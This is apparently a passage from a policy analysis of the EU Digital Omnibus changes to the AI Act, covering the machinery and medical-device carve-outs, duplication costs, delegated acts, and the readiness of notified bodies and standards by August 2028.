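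The negotiators failed to reach a deal in Strasbourg on 28 April. They reached one on 7 May, although the Council of the EU dates it to 6 May in its letter to Parliament. The deal was close to option D, with the work on standards from option B. It moved machinery to Section B and kept medical devices and the other product laws in Section A.

Four parts of the counter-offer survived in some form. The power to switch off duplicate requirements now also covers many of the provider's obligations beyond Articles 9 to 15. The Commission must exercise this power through delegated acts, which Parliament can block. The final law does not amend Article 9, so it leaves out the clarification about irrelevant risks. Parliament approved the law on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU.

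### Why machinery moved and medical devices stayed

Recital 42 of the final law, published on EUR-Lex, gives the official reasons for moving machinery: the two laws might overlap, the rules for machinery with AI needed simplifying, and machinery and its sector have a "specific nature", which the recital doesn't explain.

In its April note, the presidency explained the proposed change to Article 9 by writing that an AI safety component in a machine might not meaningfully affect most fundamental rights. If so, part of what the AI Act adds to product law matters less for machinery. A braking system still needs good data, because it has to recognise people of every size and skin colour. But it does not help decide who gets medical treatment, as software that ranks emergency patients does.

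Moving only the machinery law was also a convenient compromise, because it let the governments give Parliament part of what it wanted and keep the AI Act's structure for everything else. The Machinery Regulation already covered some safety functions that rely on machine learning, so the Commission would not have to start from nothing. Ståhl and Romani attribute the choice to hard lobbying by parts of the machinery industry, though both explanations could be true.

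As a safeguard for the move, the negotiators required the Commission to write the relevant AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028, the day the AI Act's own rules for products start. The safeguard has the same purpose as the German Medical Association's condition but is weaker, because machinery has already left Section A. If the Commission misses the deadline, there will be no AI Act requirements to fall back on.

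It is harder to explain why medical devices stayed. The argument about overlap is at least as strong for them because the MDR already requires so much, and the Commission had proposed moving them. The negotiating documents give no specific reason. The most likely reason is that the Commission's proposal to revise the MDR was still pending, so the negotiators could leave the question to that procedure. Bias and unequal results also matter more in medicine than in most machinery, which would have made the move harder for governments to accept.

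The dispute over medical devices has continued in that revision. On 3 December 2026 the TÜV-Verband criticised the position of Parliament's health committee, warning that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients.

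## Where the two sides disagree and what the evidence shows

The two sides disagree about how much the AI Act repeats product law, whether product law could take over the AI requirements without leaving gaps, and whether assessors and standards will be ready by August 2028. There is little evidence on the first point, and much of the rest depends on rules the Commission has yet to write.

### How much the two laws repeat each other

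The most specific figure for the cost of duplication comes from DIGITALEUROPE. Its press release of 7 May 2026 on the machinery deal said the move would save a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in duplicate costs in the first year. In a footnote, DIGITALEUROPE attributes the figure to *European AI Standards*, a March 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute.

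The release doesn't show how DIGITALEUROPE derived the figure from the study. The study is about putting the AI Act's standards into practice, so a cost taken from it may not come from duplication. Any law with these requirements would make a firm test its data and document its model, and that work is duplicate only if the firm has to do it twice. Moving machinery to Section B won't remove the cost of work done once, because the Commission must write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The figure is also "up to" €600,000, which is a maximum and not what a typical firm would pay.

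Official estimates are much lower, though they measure something different. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission expected the requirements to cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A supporting study put the cost of setting up a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000. Makers of medical devices already have such a system under the MDR, so they would extend it rather than build one. A small machine builder without one could face costs closer to DIGITALEUROPE's figure, but most of the money would go toward creating the system rather than duplicating existing work.

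The release also repeats a projection that the AI Act would cut AI investment by almost 20%. The projection comes from a July 2021 paper by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. That paper, published three years before the Act entered into force, also contains the estimate of €31 billion over five years. Both figures concern the Act as a whole.

The Commission has not produced a better figure. It did not carry out an impact assessment for its medical-device proposal, which the Council of the EU circulated in December 2025, because it considered one neither necessary nor appropriate. A staff paper estimates savings of more than €3 billion a year, but that total combines many changes to the MDR and IVDR and does not isolate the overlap with the AI Act.

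Comparing the requirements is more informative. For a medical device such as the lung program, the overlap looks roughly like this:

| AI Act | What the MDR already requires | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Thorough control of risks to health and safety, but not of risks to other fundamental rights | Large |
| Article 10, data | Sound clinical evidence, but no specific rules on training data or on examining them for bias | Small |
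| Article 11, documentation | A full technical file | Large, but one file already serves both laws |
| Article 12, logging | Traceability of devices, but no general duty to log how an AI system operates | Small |
| Article 13, information | Detailed instructions and stated limits, but less on interpreting AI output | Medium |
| Article 14, human oversight | Measures against errors in use, but no general duty to enable oversight | Small |
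| Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reliable performance and IT security, but nothing specific on attacks such as poisoned training data | Large |

Industry is right that the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) already covers risk management, reliability and security, but its opponents are right that it leaves gaps on data, logging and oversight. The Commission has said that the MDR does not cover human oversight, data integrity or bias. This slightly overstates the gap on data, because the MDR does require clinical data that represent the intended patients.

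The European Union's Digital Omnibus undermines legislators' claim in its recital 37 that the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them". Its new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where a Section A law already protects people equally well, and that power would have little point if nothing overlapped.

Under Article 2(13), the Commission can limit an AI Act duty only if the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as that duty does, and if the limit does not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify which duties it is limiting, which AI systems the limits apply to, how far they go and on what conditions. For the lung program, the Commission might accept the MDR's risk management in place of Article 9 for health risks but keep Article 9 for discrimination.

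The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. It doesn't cover Article 26, so hospitals would keep their duties as deployers. It also doesn't cover Articles 72 and 73, so providers would still have to monitor their systems and report incidents.

This answers much, but not all, of DIGITALEUROPE's objection to the joint assessment procedure. The Commission can limit a duty under Article 2(13), but it can't make the two laws define "risk" or "substantial modification" in the same way. Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* likewise concludes that makers still face a dual framework.

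The delegated acts will be the best available measure of how much duplication there is. Limits on many duties would support the industry's case. Limits on only a few would weaken it, although the Commission might also limit only a few because equivalence is hard to prove. Makers may not know the result for some time after August 2027. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three, so an act adopted on the last permitted day might not enter into force until February 2028.

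### Machinery as the test of product law

The Digital Omnibus gives the Commission less freedom over machinery than it has in sectors such as aviation, where it only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account. For machinery, it must adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the essential health and safety requirements. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's. They must reflect the "relevant" requirements in:

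- Articles 8 to 15, the core requirements for high-risk systems
- Article 17, on quality management
- Article 19, on keeping logs
- Article 72, on monitoring after sale
- Article 73, on reporting serious incidents

The word "relevant" leaves the Commission some discretion, and the list omits the deployer's duties in Article 26. An employer that runs AI-controlled forklifts would still have duties under workplace safety law, but not the AI Act's specific duties on oversight and monitoring. The European Union's text also allows the Commission to add "health and safety requirements", which may not cover bias that causes other kinds of harm. This hardly matters for the forklift, because a braking system that fails to recognise some workers is a safety problem. It could matter more for a machine that also records how fast each worker performs.

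The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, already has some rules on machine learning. Safety components with self-evolving behaviour need an outside assessment, even if the maker follows harmonised standards. The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. The system must also record data on safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year.

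That last rule partly addresses Ståhl and Romani's forklift example, in which no record showed why the emergency brake had failed. If the forklift's AI counts as self-evolving, there should be a record. But the record is meant to let authorities check conformity on a reasoned request, so an injured worker might not get to see it. The Machinery Regulation also has no equivalent of the AI Act's Article 10 on the quality of training data, and such a requirement is the most important thing the delegated act could add.

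Parliament and the Council have two months to object to the machinery act, and either can extend this by two more. To be sure of meeting the August 2028 deadline, the Commission would therefore have to adopt the act by about the beginning of April 2028. Manufacturers would need the text well before then to design their products.

Until standards or common specifications for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers who apply those adopted under the AI Act are presumed to conform with the machinery requirements on high-risk AI. This would help if the machinery standards were late, but not much if the delegated act were late, because most of the requirements the presumption is meant to cover would not yet exist.

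In that case, makers of new machines would have to follow only the Machinery Regulation's existing rules. This is a real risk because the Commission was also late with its guidelines on high-risk AI.

The TIC Council predicted a gap of five to ten years for the wider move to Section B, but a gap that long seems unlikely for machinery because the Commission has a legal duty, a date and an existing set of requirements to adapt. A delay of some months seems more plausible. It will matter more whether the act contains real rules on data and oversight or only general statements about safe AI.

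### The weaker plan for medical devices

The Commission's proposal to revise the MDR and IVDR, COM(2025) 1023, would give patients a weaker guarantee than the Digital Omnibus gives machinery workers. The proposal would move both laws to Section B. Under the key recital, which the Standing Committee of European Doctors reproduces in its amendments (CPME, 2026), the Commission "may" then set AI requirements "where needed", taking the AI Act's requirements into account. The recital does not require the Commission to act and sets no deadline.

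Some lawyers and assessors expect the Commission to use the power fully. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* says the Commission would update the essential requirements in Annex I of both regulations and rely heavily on common specifications. Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD told RAPS that the AI Act's requirements would in effect move into those annexes. They may be right, but the recital doesn't oblige the Commission to do this. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* describes the treatment of AI under Section B laws as "light-touch".

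Opponents object that this leaves too much to the Commission. In a joint letter of 15 July 2026, organisations representing consumers, digital rights, doctors, pharmacists, hospitals and standardisation called the plan an "unacceptable rollback" and asked legislators to keep both laws in Section A (BEUC, *The AI Act must keep regulating AI embedded medical devices*, 2026). In March, Health Action International had warned that Parliament's similar plan in the omnibus would leave medical AI with its high-risk label but without the obligations that make the label meaningful.

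Olbrechts replied for the manufacturers that human oversight, data governance and logging would remain intact. But he was defending Parliament's version, which would have made the AI Act's requirements count as essential requirements under the MDR. The Commission's proposal would not do this, so his assurance does not apply to it.

The proposal would also loosen the MDR. According to the text the Council of the EU circulated, notified bodies would be less involved in assessing class IIa and IIb devices, and some software would move to a lower risk class. Certificates would no longer be limited to five years, though notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews. This weakens the argument that medical AI doesn't need the AI Act because the MDR is already strict.

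The Commission has evidence for loosening the MDR. Its evaluation found that the MDR and IVDR had made devices safer, but often at disproportionate cost, and that some innovative and niche devices had become less available. Patients lose out when a useful device never reaches the market. The evaluation therefore supports making the MDR cheaper to comply with, but it doesn't show that the AI Act's requirements are what should be cut.

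Parliament's public health committee, which leads on the file with the German MEP Oliver Schenk as rapporteur, adopted its position on 3 December 2026. The summary by RAPS and the criticism from the TÜV-Verband both suggest that the committee kept the move to Section B in some form. The conditions it attached matter more than the move itself, because a binding duty with a date would meet many of the objections.

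The full Parliament is due to vote this month, and the Council must also agree to the final law. Reaching agreement may be difficult, because in April the governments refused to move all the Section A laws. MedTech Europe said in its May newsletter that medical devices still face parallel requirements because of the Council's position. It now sees the MDR revision as the main route to a single set of rules.

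Legislators could remove much of the disagreement by copying the machinery provision into the MDR, including its duty to act, list of articles and date. They could improve it by adding the German Medical Association's condition that the move take effect only once the replacement rules apply. Hospitals' duties as deployers would still need a separate solution, because the machinery provision doesn't cover them.

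### Assessors and standards by August 2028

If the designation of notified bodies for AI begins only in early 2027, as Team-NB thought possible, none has been designated yet. There is no record yet of how long AI designation takes, so the best guide is the experience of designation under the MDR.

Experience with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) is discouraging. Legislators adopted the MDR in April 2017, but very few notified bodies had been designated when it took effect in May 2021, and manufacturers faced bottlenecks. By December 2025 there were 51 bodies for the MDR and 19 for the IVDR, according to the proposal circulated by the Council of the EU. The Commission's evaluation describes designation as fragmented and lengthy. Legislators postponed the deadlines for older devices under both regulations, twice for in vitro diagnostics.

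Designation for AI should be faster, because the bodies already exist, can reuse documents and may be able to assess AI while they wait for designation. But medical notified bodies will be working through the last of the older devices just as the AI rules start, because the postponed MDR deadlines for those devices fall on 31 December 2027 and 31 December 2028.

DIGITALEUROPE's warning of a shortage rests on an estimate of about 20 applicants among 44 medical notified bodies. That estimate predates the July amendments and their deadline for applications. It also doesn't measure how much work the applicants can handle. Twenty bodies might be enough if they were large and already certified most medical software, but not if they were small.

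The dispute over the MDR could itself make the shortage worse. If medical devices move to Section B, a body that assesses only medical devices may no longer need designation under the AI Act. Some bodies might therefore put off hiring AI specialists until they know the outcome. If the devices then stay in Section A, those bodies will have lost time they needed for hiring.

Standards are also far behind, and only the quality management standard had been published by October 2026. The rest may leave gaps even once finished. DIGITALEUROPE cites a report by the news service MLex that the European standards bodies, in an internal assessment, predicted significant gaps because they were working to fixed delivery dates.

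The lung program needs a notified body anyway, so the delay mainly adds uncertainty about what that body will accept. Toy makers that can no longer assess their own products would have to compete for a notified body's time.

Leaving the work to product committees, as DIGITALEUROPE suggests, would probably make the standards more usable, but under that proposal the committees would adapt the same general AI standards that are now late. Moving a law to Section B would not avoid that delay, as the interim arrangement for machinery shows.

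Joint standards are supposed to help makers comply with both the AI Act and the product-safety laws. The Act's amended Article 40(2) tells the Commission to request them "without undue delay" but sets no date for the request or for the finished standards. Recital 21 says they should build on AI standards already cited in the Official Journal, so most of the work can't be completed until those exist. The Commission's guidelines on combining procedures do have a deadline, 1 August 2027, the day before its acts under Article 2(13) are due. If the Commission meets both deadlines, makers will have a year to decide which procedures to merge and which duties they can drop.

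The rules will apply on 2 August 2028 whether or not any of this is ready, and another postponement would require a new law. The repeated extensions for medical devices show that legislators are willing to pass one, but the Commission concluded that those extensions had not solved the underlying problems.

By early 2028 it should be clear whether manufacturers can meet the date. For the lung program, the useful figures will be the number of notified bodies that hold the codes for both medical devices and image-processing AI, and the time they take to accept a new file.
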